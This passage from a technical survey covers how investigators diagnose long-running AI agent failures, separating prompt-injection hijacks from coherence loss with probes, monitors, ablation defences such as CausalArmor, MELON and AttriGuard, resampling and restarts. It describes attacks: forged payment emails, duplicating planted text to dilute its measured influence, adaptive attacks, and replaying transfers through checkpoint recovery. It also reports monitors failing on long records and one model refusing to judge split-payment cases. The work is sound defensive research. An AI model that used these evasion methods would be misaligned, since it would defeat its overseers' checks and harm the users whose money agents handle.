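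Activations seem to contain useful information about where a run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B located the decisive step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. But deviation from normal activations is a weak guide by itself. Jin and colleagues tested an earlier method, OAT, which learns how internal states develop in successful runs and flags steps that depart from that pattern. It found the decisive step in 9.7% of the short runs, which was worse than random choice. Their own method uses deviation from successful runs as one of two inputs, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

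To tell a hijack from coherence loss, an investigator would want an injection probe that does not raise an alarm when an agent loses its task without an attacker. None of these injection-probe studies appears to have tested for this on long benign runs. Abdelnabi and colleagues used single exchanges, and the experiment with benign-trained probes stopped at eight tool steps. Kale and Vishwanath included runs without attacks, but only on AgentDojo's short office and banking tasks. Their results make this gap a concern, because a probe that has learned to respond to position or length could raise false alarms late in a long run, when coherence loss is also more likely.

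### Monitors that read long records

A language model can also act as a monitor, reading the record and comparing it with the user's request, but its judgment can get worse as the record grows. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this with a simulated task from ShadeArena, a set of tests for monitors. In the task, an agent reads a user's email to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. The monitor receives the agent's tool calls and their results, but not its reasoning, and gives the run a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

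The researchers lengthened the records with harmless email and file searches, up to more than 50,000 tokens. They then inserted one of four violations near the beginning, middle or end:

- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the right one.
- It pays the wrong person for a role named in a file.
- It splits a forbidden payment into several small ones.
- It spends money from a category the user had ruled out.

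Each violating run was paired with a harmless one, and there were 20 runs for each combination of length and position. The main measure was the monitor's average score for the violating runs minus its average score for the harmless ones. A monitor that gives every run the same high or low score gets zero on this measure.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap was reasonable in short records and close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Besides missing violations, monitors sometimes gave harmless runs higher scores than violating ones in records longer than 30,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge at least 80% of the split-payment cases at every length, apparently because it took the question as a request to help with money laundering.

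Yang and colleagues got better results by splitting the work between two models. One extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger, and the other judged the ledger without access to the full record. The gap then stayed above 1.5 for most violations, even in the longest records. However, they wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type of violation, specifying what sort of fact to look for. An investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong couldn't tailor the prompts this way. The models were also from the Claude 3.5 to 4.5 families, and newer ones may handle 50,000 tokens better.

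*The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a test, on records of 2 to 64 turns, of whether monitors fail because they lack information or because they read the records poorly. With a single record, the monitors scored between 49.6 and 50.3% at every length, because nothing in it distinguished good behaviour from bad. With a pair of records and a rule for judging them, the monitors had enough information, and most could handle long records. But two of the seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short records did barely better than chance on long ones, so a company would have to test its monitor on records as long as the ones its agents produce.

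## Testing which input drove an action

A record can show that an agent read a forged email and then made a bad payment, but not that the email caused the payment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished transcript can't be used to tell a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. To test whether something in an agent's history caused the failure, an investigator should change only that thing, let the same agent continue, and see whether it behaves differently.

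An ablation test checks which input drove an action by removing or weakening one part of the context and seeing whether the agent still chooses the same action. Three defences against prompt injection use this method. CausalArmor deletes parts of the context one at a time, MELON hides the user's request, and AttriGuard weakens the commands in outside text. None of their designers set out to test agents that had lost coherence, so most of what follows about coherence loss is inference.

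### Removing one input at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, start from the idea that the user's request should be the main reason for what an agent does. Their program waits until the agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one that can do serious harm, such as sending money or running a command. It then measures how much each part of the context contributed to that choice. The influence of part X on action Y is

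Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

where P(Y | C) is the probability that the model chooses Y given the full context C. If removing X makes no difference, its influence is 0. If removing X cuts the probability to a tenth, its influence is log 10, or about 2.3. A negative influence means that X was discouraging the action.

The program calculates this for the user's request and for each untrusted span, which in CausalArmor is one tool result. In ordinary AgentDojo runs, the request generally had the most influence on privileged actions. In successful hijacks, the request's influence collapsed, often to almost nothing, while one span's influence rose sharply.

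Long tool calls tend to produce larger differences than short ones, so the program divides each influence by the number of tokens in the call. It flags a span S if

Δ̄_S > Δ̄_U − τ

where the bars mark influence per token, U is the user's request and τ is an adjustable margin. At the default margin of zero, the rule flags any span with more influence than the request. Raising τ flags more spans. When the program flags a span, another model rewrites it to remove any instructions but keep the facts. The program also blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, and the agent chooses again.

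Kim and colleagues say that low influence from the request is not by itself a sign of attack. An agent can also stop following the request because of an ordinary failure of ability, but then no span's influence should spike. Low influence from the request can therefore point to either a hijack or coherence loss, while a spike in one span's influence should point only to a hijack. Together, the two measurements are the nearest thing agents have to the structured residuals of control engineering.

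### The invoice payment in numbers

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the two measurements would work for the invoice agent. In the ordinary payment, the user's request includes the account number. In the hijack, the number comes from the forged email. In the coherence-loss case, a summary has dropped the approved list, and the outdated number appears on the invoice and in records of old payments.

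| Case | Probability of the payment | Without the request | Lowest without any one span | Request's influence | Largest span influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| Hijack | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.4 |
| Coherence loss | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The email's influence, for example, is log(0.80/0.01), or about 4.4. The request drives the ordinary payment, the email drives the hijacked one, and no single input drives the payment in the coherence loss case.

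The published rule misses that difference. With a margin of zero, it flags the email because 4.4 is more than 0.03, but it also flags a harmless span in the coherence loss case because 0.18 is more than 0.07. Dividing by the length of the call doesn't help, because that shrinks both influences by the same factor.

To tell the two cases apart, the rule also needs a minimum for the span's own influence. A minimum of 1 would work here, but it would have to be lower if influence were measured per token, because for a call of 40 tokens the two values would be only about 0.11 and 0.005. This condition is an inference from the definition and isn't part of CausalArmor, and nobody has measured where the minimum should be.

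A stricter margin, requiring the span's influence to exceed the request's by at least 1, would also separate these two cases. But it could fail when the request makes the action less likely. Suppose the request forbids payments to unlisted accounts, and removing it would raise the probability of the payment from 0.30 to 0.90. The request's influence is then about −1.1, and a harmless span with an influence of 0.18 exceeds it by almost 1.3. That span would meet the margin but still fall below the minimum.

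Low influence from every input is only weak evidence of coherence loss. The example also depends on the outdated number appearing in several places. If it had appeared only on the invoice, removing the invoice would have made the payment very unlikely, and the test could not have distinguished that harmless document from the forged email.

An ablation test can't detect a missing instruction either, because there is nothing to remove. The investigator has to put the instruction back, as Chen did when restoring a workplace rule to GLM-5.1's summary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this kind of repair a "healed history". If the invoice agent refuses the payment once it has the approved list again, the missing list contributed to the failure. That doesn't rule out an attacker, since a forged email may have worked only because the list was gone. To test for both causes, the investigator should restore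 the list in one rerun and remove the email in another. If each change stops the payment on its own, the failure required both the missing list and the email.

### How well CausalArmor works

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with three styles of planted text. These are the results for AgentDojo's standard attack:

| Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, defended | Time on ordinary tasks |
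|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% | 0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 0% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22 times |

With CausalArmor, almost no attacks succeeded. The two stronger models had resisted most of these attacks without it, and their completion rate on ordinary tasks was 6 to 7 percentage points lower with it.

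The researchers also used DoomArena, where the attacker is a language model that reads the agent's conversation with a customer and rewrites a shop's product catalogue based on it. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

These figures measure how well the rule protects an agent, which doesn't show that it can diagnose a hijack. A program that cleaned every tool result could also stop most attacks, but it would be useless for identifying a cause. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, had no access to CausalArmor's code, so they rebuilt its measurement from the published formulas. The rebuilt rule flagged at least one span in 18 of 26 privileged decisions from runs without an attack. When the rule is used only to trigger cleaning, each such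 mistake adds about 2.4 seconds, but if it had been used for diagnosis, all 18 would have been false reports of a hijack. The sample is small and the original program may behave somewhat differently, but an investigator shouldn't treat a flag at margin zero as a finding.

### Hiding the user's request

CausalArmor checks whether an action becomes less likely when a particular span is removed. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier defence, checks whether outside text is enough to produce the action without the user's request. At each step, MELON runs the model a second time with the same tool results but replaces the request with a neutral prompt: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." If the second run makes the same tool call as the real agent, the call probably didn't depend on the user, and MELON stops the agent. In the second run,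 the model should summarize ordinary invoices without paying anyone, but it may try to make the payment if the tool results include the forged email.

The two runs can reach the attacker's call at different times because the real agent may do some of the user's work first, so MELON keeps every call from the masked runs and compares each of the real agent's calls with all of them. It compares the calls by meaning and ignores the text the agent writes alongside them. When the researchers included that text, the strongest attack's success rate rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs could word their responses differently while making the same call.

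With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%. It roughly doubled the cost of model calls, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks, and in all nine the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks. They may be right, but an agent that follows outside instructions because its user told it to has not been hijacked.

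The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the attacker got what they wanted through the agent's written response, for example by having it recommend an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare.

MELON would probably not flag the bad summary as a hijack, because a model that is only summarizing invoices is unlikely to pay an outdated account. The lack of an alert wouldn't be evidence of coherence loss, though, since MELON also shouldn't raise one when an agent is working normally.

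### Weakening the commands in outside text

Deleting a document removes its facts along with any commands. An agent that needs an invoice to find the account number can't make even a correct payment once the invoice is deleted. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns each step with a rewritten version of the outside text, meant to keep the facts and weaken only the commands, and blocks any tool call that the rerun doesn't support.

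Three design choices keep harmless differences from looking like attacks. First, the rerun copies the agent's real earlier actions and changes only the tool results. If the second agent ran freely from the start, small differences in planning would build up until the two agents were doing different things.

The rewriting has three levels. Level 1 turns structured data into plain sentences. Level 2 also turns orders into descriptions, so an instruction to send a file becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it. Level 3 also weakens the stated reasons for an action, such as a claim that a payment is required to finish the task. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time at level 1 and never at levels 2 and 3. Most of the experiments used level 2.

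Third, the calls don't have to match exactly. The rerun must call the same tool, but if the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's request. Requiring identical arguments stopped the attacks just as well but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.6% to 64.7%.

AttriGuard stopped every static (fixed-wording) attack across four models and two benchmarks. He et al. then gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.6% of these adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for three other defences. The highest rate was for MELON, which had stopped every static attack on the same cases. Allowing 500 attempts didn't raise AttriGuard's rate. With AttriGuard's rerun, agents used roughly twice as many tokens and took about three times as long to complete tasks.

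All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there. Visiting the site was a plausible part of the user's task, so the agent did it without a command, and the call remained after the rewriting. A forged notice that a supplier has changed banks might work the same way, because it contains no command and the rewritten version would still include the new account number.

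One result suggests that an incoherent agent can fail this test too. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls, AttriGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed by roughly 20%. He and colleagues attribute this to the model's instability over long runs. They say its calls varied between the original run and the rerun even without an attack, so AttriGuard blocked legitimate calls as if an attacker had caused them. They don't report a separate count of these false alarms, so no direct measurement supports this explanation.

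An agent that has lost coherence in a consistent way would probably pass AttriGuard's test. If the invoice agent's summary lacks the approved list, the rerun lacks it too, and the agent is likely to make the same payment. An agent that imitates its own earlier mistakes would still see them in the rerun. So AttriGuard may correctly clear a consistently wrong agent but mistake an erratic one for a hijacked one. Rerunning the step with the original text would show how much the agent's action varies on its own.

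### Influence spread over several texts

Removing one input at a time doesn't work well when another input can take its place. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to find the release date of a television season. One text contains a planted instruction to answer April 22, 2025, and another honestly gives the same date. Removing either text changes little because the other is enough to produce the answer, so both get a low score.

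An attacker could hide the forged email's influence by sending it twice. Suppose the payment has a probability of 0.80 with both copies in the context, 0.78 with one and 0.01 with neither. Each copy has an influence of about 0.03, but the pair has an influence of 4.4. Since the request's influence is also near zero, the hijack would look like coherence loss if each copy is tested separately. An investigator who finds similar texts should remove them together.

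The user's request can be affected in the same way. Agents often restate their task in plans and summaries, so deleting the original request may change little even if the agent is following it. This is another reason to give little weight to a low score for the request, especially late in a long run.

A more thorough method is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a text to different combinations of the others. With 20 texts there are more than a million combinations, so researchers sample them. *TracLLM* reduces the work further by scoring groups of texts, discarding the groups that matter least, and splitting the rest until only single texts remain. It found 89% of the malicious texts in one set of poisoned documents. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a Shapley estimate for failures that several steps of a run cause together.

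Kim and colleagues accept that an ideal attacker could spread the influence so thinly that no span stands out. They think this would be hard in ordinary language, because some piece of text usually has to turn the set-up into an immediate demand. Their AgentDojo tests support this for attacks that unfold over several turns, but the tests did not include attacks written to keep every score low. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that tracks its scores over several steps, which might help with influence that builds gradually.

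### Reasoning that repeats the attack

An agent may also write the attacker's demand into its own reasoning, where it can remain after the original text is removed. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a banking agent to follow the instructions in a file of notices from a landlord. Planted text in the file claimed that this was only a preview and that the agent had to send a payment to unlock the rest. The defence removed that text, but the agent had already written in its reasoning that it needed to make the payment, so it looked up the bank details and sent the money. When the defence also blanked out the reasoning, the agent dealt with the landlord's real notice about a rent increase. Across all the models and attacks compared, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time with the blanking and 1.75% without it.

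This could also mislead an investigator. If the invoice agent has written that the supplier's account changed, deleting the email may barely reduce the probability of the payment. The email would then seem to have little influence, so the hijack could again look like coherence loss. AttriGuard stopped every static attack, but it may have the same weakness because its rerun copies the agent's earlier reasoning as well as its tool calls.

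A useful test would remove all the reasoning that came after the email, then run the agent once with the email and once without it. If the agent makes the payment only with the email, the email is the more likely cause. The run without the email isn't enough on its own, because removing the reasoning also removes the agent's legitimate plans, which could change its next action for unrelated reasons.

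### Scores from a different model

The influence formula needs the probability that the agent's model assigns to its action, but many commercial models don't provide it. CausalArmor therefore uses a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, as a proxy. It measures how likely the proxy is to produce the agent's action with and without each part of the context.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) provides some support for this shortcut. In its experiments, influence scores from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated strongly with those from a model with 70 billion. However, the experiments tested question answering, and each small model came from the same family as the large one, whereas Gemma and Claude come from different families.

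Kim and colleagues tested their proxies by counting how many attacks got through. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. This is good evidence that a proxy can trigger a defence, but it doesn't show that the proxy's scores match the agent's own, which the researchers couldn't obtain at scale.

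The difference could matter more for coherence loss, because Chen found that models vary widely in how often they break rules after compaction. A proxy with the same context as the invoice agent might assign the wrong payment a low probability from the start, and its scores would then be little help in explaining why the agent made the payment.

The test also takes more computation on long runs. By step 140 the invoice agent could have 139 tool results, so the proxy would have to process 141 versions of the context: the full one, one without the request and one without each result. Liu and colleagues reuse calculations for the text before each deletion, which saves about half the computation. They also test whole paragraphs before individual sentences.

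### Users who delegate decisions to a document

A user can authorize a payment without supplying every detail. In an example from Ahad and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The tool result strongly influences the payment, but the user still chose who gets the money.

To measure this effect, they built 24 cases in which the action and the user's permission stay the same and only the source of one necessary value changes, from the request to a legitimate tool. The CausalArmor-style score is the request's influence minus the influence of the untrusted text, so a lower score makes the action look more like an attack. Moving the value to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both scoring models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

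With Llama, an ordinary lookup lowered the score by an average of 1.18. Replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one, such as a payment to someone else, lowered it by an average of only 0.53.

Adjusting the margin doesn't solve this. At a margin of zero, Llama's scores flagged 62.5% of the authorized actions and 75% of the unauthorized ones. A margin strict enough to avoid flagging any authorized action missed 75% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. The proposed minimum for a span's influence could help separate a hijack from the kind of coherence loss in the invoice example, but not from a normal payment that depends on a looked-up account number.

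AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, is not meant to handle the extreme case, where a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker can then control the agent without trickery. Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on less extreme cases, with outside text that conflicted with the user's request. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unauthorized calls passed without review more often than authorized ones because they more often reappeared unchanged in the rerun. Among calls that reached the reviewing model, AttriGuard blocked 85% of the unauthorized ones and 66% of the authorized ones.

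AttriGuard still gave useful protection in complete runs of 14 tasks. With conflicting text in the context, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases. But in all nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorized action, the user didn't get the authorized result.

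Ahad and colleagues conclude that a system should check permission separately from influence. For the invoice agent, the system can check permission against a copy of the approved list kept outside the context. An ablation test can then help an investigator decide which document to examine.

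## Repeating a step and restarting from an earlier state

An ablation test can mislead because a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same context can lead to different actions. An investigator can measure this variation with a resampling test, which asks the model for its next action many times from the same context, without carrying any out, and counts how often the answers agree. An agent that keeps choosing the same wrong action probably has a different problem from one that does something new each time.

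The investigator has to decide what counts as the same action. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models do 19 office tasks ten times each. The sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments scored 0.69, where 1 means identical runs. The variation in arguments did not predict whether a run succeeded, since much of it was in wording or date formats. For the invoice agent, two payments that differ only in the attached note should count as the same action, but payments to different accounts should not.

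### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians split the expected error of repeated predictions into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average answer to the right one, and variance measures how far the individual answers scatter around their average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this to repeated answers from a single model. They define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error:

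error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value near 1 means almost all of its error comes from inconsistency. Despite its name, the metric doesn't measure whether an agent has lost coherence. An agent that has lost the approved list and pays the same wrong account every time has lost coherence, but its error-incoherence is close to 0.

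Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, with at least 30 samples per question in most tasks. The tasks included multiple-choice exams, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software. For SWE-bench, they repeated the whole task 30 times rather than repeating one step within it.

Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because questions that need more reasoning tend to be harder, the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This suggests that some inconsistency is normal late in a run, so an investigator should compare step 140 with healthy runs of about the same length. It doesn't show that length causes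 the inconsistency, because a model that is already confused may write more.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the ratio ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent although it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, the paper's author has since suggested a narrower label, closer to consistency of errors across samples. The ratio is useful for diagnosis only alongside the failure rate.

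The ratio can also hide scatter when the score is only pass or fail. In SWE-bench, a program scores each unit test as 1 or 0. If the agent passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. An agent that always fails therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, even if it fails in a different way each time. To see this scatter, an investigator has to record which wrong action the agent chose.

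### Thirty repeats of the invoice step

Suppose an investigator repeats step 140 of the invoice agent's run 30 times. The right action is to hold the invoice and ask someone, because the account isn't on the approved list. These counts are invented to show how the test works:

| Case | Most common action | Different actions | Error-incoherence by action | Error-incoherence by pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
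| Hijack | 27 pay one new account | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random coherence loss | 6 reopen the invoice | 9 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Lost approval list | 28 pay one outdated account | 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the hijack and lost-list cases, the agent holds the invoice in the remaining repeats. In the random case, the nine actions occur 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 times, and holding the invoice is one of the two actions that occur 4 times.

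The fourth column uses a version of the decomposition that treats each action as a separate category. The variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, and the total error is twice the share of wrong actions. In the random case, the variance is 1 − 120/900, or 0.87, and the total error is 1.73. Dividing the variance by the total error gives 0.50. The pass-or-fail column barely separates the three cases.

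The test separates directed failure from undirected failure, but it doesn't separate malicious causes from benign ones. The hijack and the lost list give nearly the same result, and the corrupted record probably would too. Inherited goal drift can also be steady. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs other evidence, such as whether the company has paid that account before.

Ordinary agents often repeat the same wrong answer when they rerun a task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 research questions ten times each, with no attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some answers marked wrong were correct but written slightly differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", so the true shares are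 probably somewhat lower.

Mehta also gives a formula for how far the measured agreement could be from the true value. With k repeats, the margin at 95% confidence is at most √(ln 40 / (2k)). That is 78 percentage points for 3 repeats, 43 for 10 and about 25 for 30. Thirty repeats are enough to tell 90% agreement from 20%, but not to distinguish 27 payments from 28.

A majority vote among the repeats wouldn't fix a directed failure, since most of them would give the attacker's account or the outdated one. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. In Mehta's experiment, a vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

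### Repeats of hijacked agents

Hägele and colleagues didn't test any hijacked agents, but Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, using AgentDojo. They replayed each run exactly up to the step where the agent first read the planted text, then let the agent continue several times in the simulated workplace. They counted a continuation as a hijack if the agent made a harmful call containing the attacker's account number, address or similar detail. They analysed 18,091 continuations.

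The main measure is the share of the variation in outcomes that is already determined when the agent reads the text. It is 1 if every situation leads to a hijack either every time or never. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.91 when the model acted without reasoning first and 0.62 when it reasoned. With reasoning, the proportion of situations with mixed outcomes rose from 7% to 28%.

For most of the models, two continuations from the same point had the same outcome 90 to 99% of the time without reasoning and 65 to 94% of the time with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent even without reasoning, at 77%. So the 27 out of 30 in the invoice example is plausible for some agents, but a hijacked agent that reasons could easily pay the attacker in 16 repeats and hold the invoice in 14. Its error-incoherence would then be 0.47, almost the same as in the random case. The failure would still be recognizable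 as directed because all 16 wrong actions would be payments to one account, whereas the 26 wrong actions in the random case are spread over eight kinds.

An investigator should therefore look at how the wrong actions are distributed, not only at overall agreement. How well this works must still be inferred, because Jia and colleagues recorded only whether the agent complied or resisted and had no agents that had lost coherence for comparison.

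Uncertainty about individual words is a poor substitute for counting actions. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied nine open models in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Hijacked agents usually obeyed the attacker at the next step, but their word choices were less certain than those of agents that stayed on task. An investigator who expected a hijacked agent to be confident could mistake that uncertainty for confusion.

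The repeats should also start before the agent's reasoning about the step. If the full reasoning stays in the context, the repeats will agree partly because the agent has already written down what it will do. When Jia and colleagues kept only the first 30% of the reasoning and let the agent continue from there, it repeated the original outcome 73% of the time, rising to 84% when they kept the first 70%.

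### Restarting from an earlier state

In a restart test, the investigator returns the agent to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its state from before the failure, and lets it run again to see whether the failure comes back. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, by El Hamraoui and colleagues, divides failures into three types that differ in what a restart can do:

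- In Type I, the agent has changed nothing outside itself and the cause was a one-off misstep. A rerun probably won't repeat it.
- In Type II, the agent has also changed nothing, but the cause is still there, such as a planted email in the mailbox. A rerun will meet it again unless someone removes it or warns the agent.
- In Type III, the agent has changed something in the outside world, such as sending money. The change survives any rollback of the agent's messages.

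These types don't depend on whether anyone meant harm. The forged email and the corrupted record are both lasting causes, so the failure should return in either case. All three invoice histories also become Type III once the payment goes through, because that type depends only on what the agent did. To look for the cause, the investigator has to ignore the completed payment and ask whether the agent would choose to make it again.

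If a bad summary caused the payment, an agent restarted after the compaction gets the same summary, which lacks the approved list, and will probably make the same payment. If it restarts before the compaction, the program writes a new summary, which may or may not keep the list. Comparing restarts from several checkpoints can show roughly when the cause appeared, but a forged email that arrived at about the same time as the compaction would produce the same pattern.

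One clean rerun is weak evidence that a cause was transient. In Wang and colleagues' recreated inbox, agents deleted emails in 30% of sessions after compaction. At that rate, a single rerun would be clean 70% of the time even if nothing had improved, and a streak of clean reruns would have to reach nine before its probability fell below 5%. Mixed results are common without an attacker too. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a test of tool-using agents, 22.5% of model-task combinations succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

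### Searching backwards through the steps

El Hamraoui and colleagues also built a program that decides where to restart. An outside detector flags a step, and a small language model judges whether that step fits the task. If it doesn't, the model lists any changes the agent made, looks up the documentation of the apps involved, and sorts the changes into those the agent can undo and those it can't. The program then moves back one step and repeats the process.

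The program stops after several acceptable steps in a row, because a drifting agent can return to its task briefly. If the drifting steps only read information, it restarts the agent from just before the earliest of them. If the agent changed anything, it refers the case to a person. The invoice agent's payment at step 140 would be enough for a referral.

The search only goes backwards, so it can miss changes the agent made after the step it starts from. If the detector pointed to the forged email at step 120, the program would never examine the payment that came later. Starting from the end of the run would avoid this, but the program would have to judge more steps.

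The researchers tested the program on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as email and payments. They inserted a malicious instruction into the agent's history to cause the drift. This table shows the percentage of the task goals that the agent completed:

| Setting | GPT-4o, transient cause | GPT-4o, persistent cause | GPT-4o-mini, persistent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 35.3 | 42.5 | 20.0 |
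| Drift, no recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery by a small trained model | 27.5 | 35.0 | 7.5 |
| Recovery by the agent's own model | 32.5 | 45.0 | 12.5 |

The small model, Granite 3.3 2B, rescued no tasks when untrained. The researchers tested it untrained only in the transient setting. When the cause was persistent, the program also had to warn the restarted agent about the planted text, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning. Differences of a few points mean little here. GPT-4o's score without drift differed by 7 points between the two settings, and in the transient setting the researchers left out tasks where the program wrongly called for a person.

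These results show that a restart can rescue a task, but not that it can reveal whether an attack caused the failure. Every failure in the experiment came from a malicious instruction, including those in the transient setting, where rolling back the messages removed the instruction. A failure that disappears after a restart may therefore have been caused by an attack. The researchers didn't test recovery when the agent had changed something outside the message history.

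### Changing one thing between restarts

An investigator can also combine restarts with ablation tests. Suppose the investigator runs the invoice agent 30 times from the same checkpoint under each of four conditions and counts the payments to the unlisted account. These numbers are also invented:

| Cause | No change | Approved list restored | Email removed | Memory cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
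| Forged email | 27 | 27 | 1 | 26 |
| Lost approval list | 28 | 1 | 28 | 27 |
| Forged email and lost list together | 27 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| Poisoned memory | 27 | 26 | 27 | 1 |

Restoring the list doesn't help when the forged email is the only cause, because the list never left the context. If the investigator had restored the list and removed the email in the same rerun, the first three rows would look alike. None of these changes would stop a payment that came from the corrupted database record, so a row with no improvement is a reason to check the tools and their data.

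Rerunning the step unchanged shows how often the failure returns by itself. Another control would be to remove a harmless document about as long as the email, since any deletion could affect the agent's choice. The list should go back where it was before the compaction, because a new reminder at the end of the context might make the agent more careful whatever caused the failure.

Even restarting the run from the beginning doesn't remove a cause stored in the agent's memory. If the payments stop once the memory is emptied, the cause was probably there, but an attacker may not have written it. The agent could have saved its own mistaken note that the outdated account was correct.

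To find the memory entry responsible, the investigator can remove half the entries, check whether the failure persists, and repeat the process on the half that contains the cause. With 64 entries, this takes six rounds if a single entry causes the failure. It works less well if the agent has copied a bad example into new entries, as it can in *MemoryGraft*, because removing either half may not stop the failure.

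### Randomness, cost and side effects

A model's temperature controls the randomness of its word choices. Setting it to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, *ACRFence*, 2026). Setting it to zero would also make the test less realistic, since the original failure happened at the agent's normal temperature. The investigator should keep that temperature and repeat the step often enough to measure the variation.

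The agent's surroundings can also change between runs. If the attacker has deleted the forged email since the payment, a restarted agent won't find it, and the failure will seem transient. Jia and colleagues avoided this by replaying the recorded tool calls in a simulation and checking that the rebuilt context matched the original exactly. They checked two of the four sets of tasks, and the only mismatch was a tool result that included the current time.

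Repeating one step takes far fewer model responses than restarting a run. Thirty repeats of step 140 need 30 responses, while 30 restarts from the end of step 100 need about 1,200 to get through step 140. Doing 30 restarts for each of the four conditions in the invoice table would take about 4,800. An investigator can avoid most of these by repeating the single step first and restarting only if the result leaves several possible causes. Repeating the step is enough to test the email or the list, but it can't show whether the program would lose the list again in a new summary.

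Restarting an agent with access to real accounts can repeat the harm. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob with a randomly generated reference number. Bob controls a service that the agent uses to confirm receipt, and makes it return a response that crashes the agent. The program restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again with a new reference number. The bank detects duplicates by reference number, so it treats the second transfer as new.

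In one test, Claude Code, a coding agent, ran on Qwen3-32B and was connected to a simulated bank. All ten restored runs made a duplicate payment, and none of ten runs without a restore did. An attacker can therefore use the recovery system to get paid twice. In another test, the restored agent still held a single-use approval it had already used. Reusing the approval worked in both attempts when the server checked only the signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

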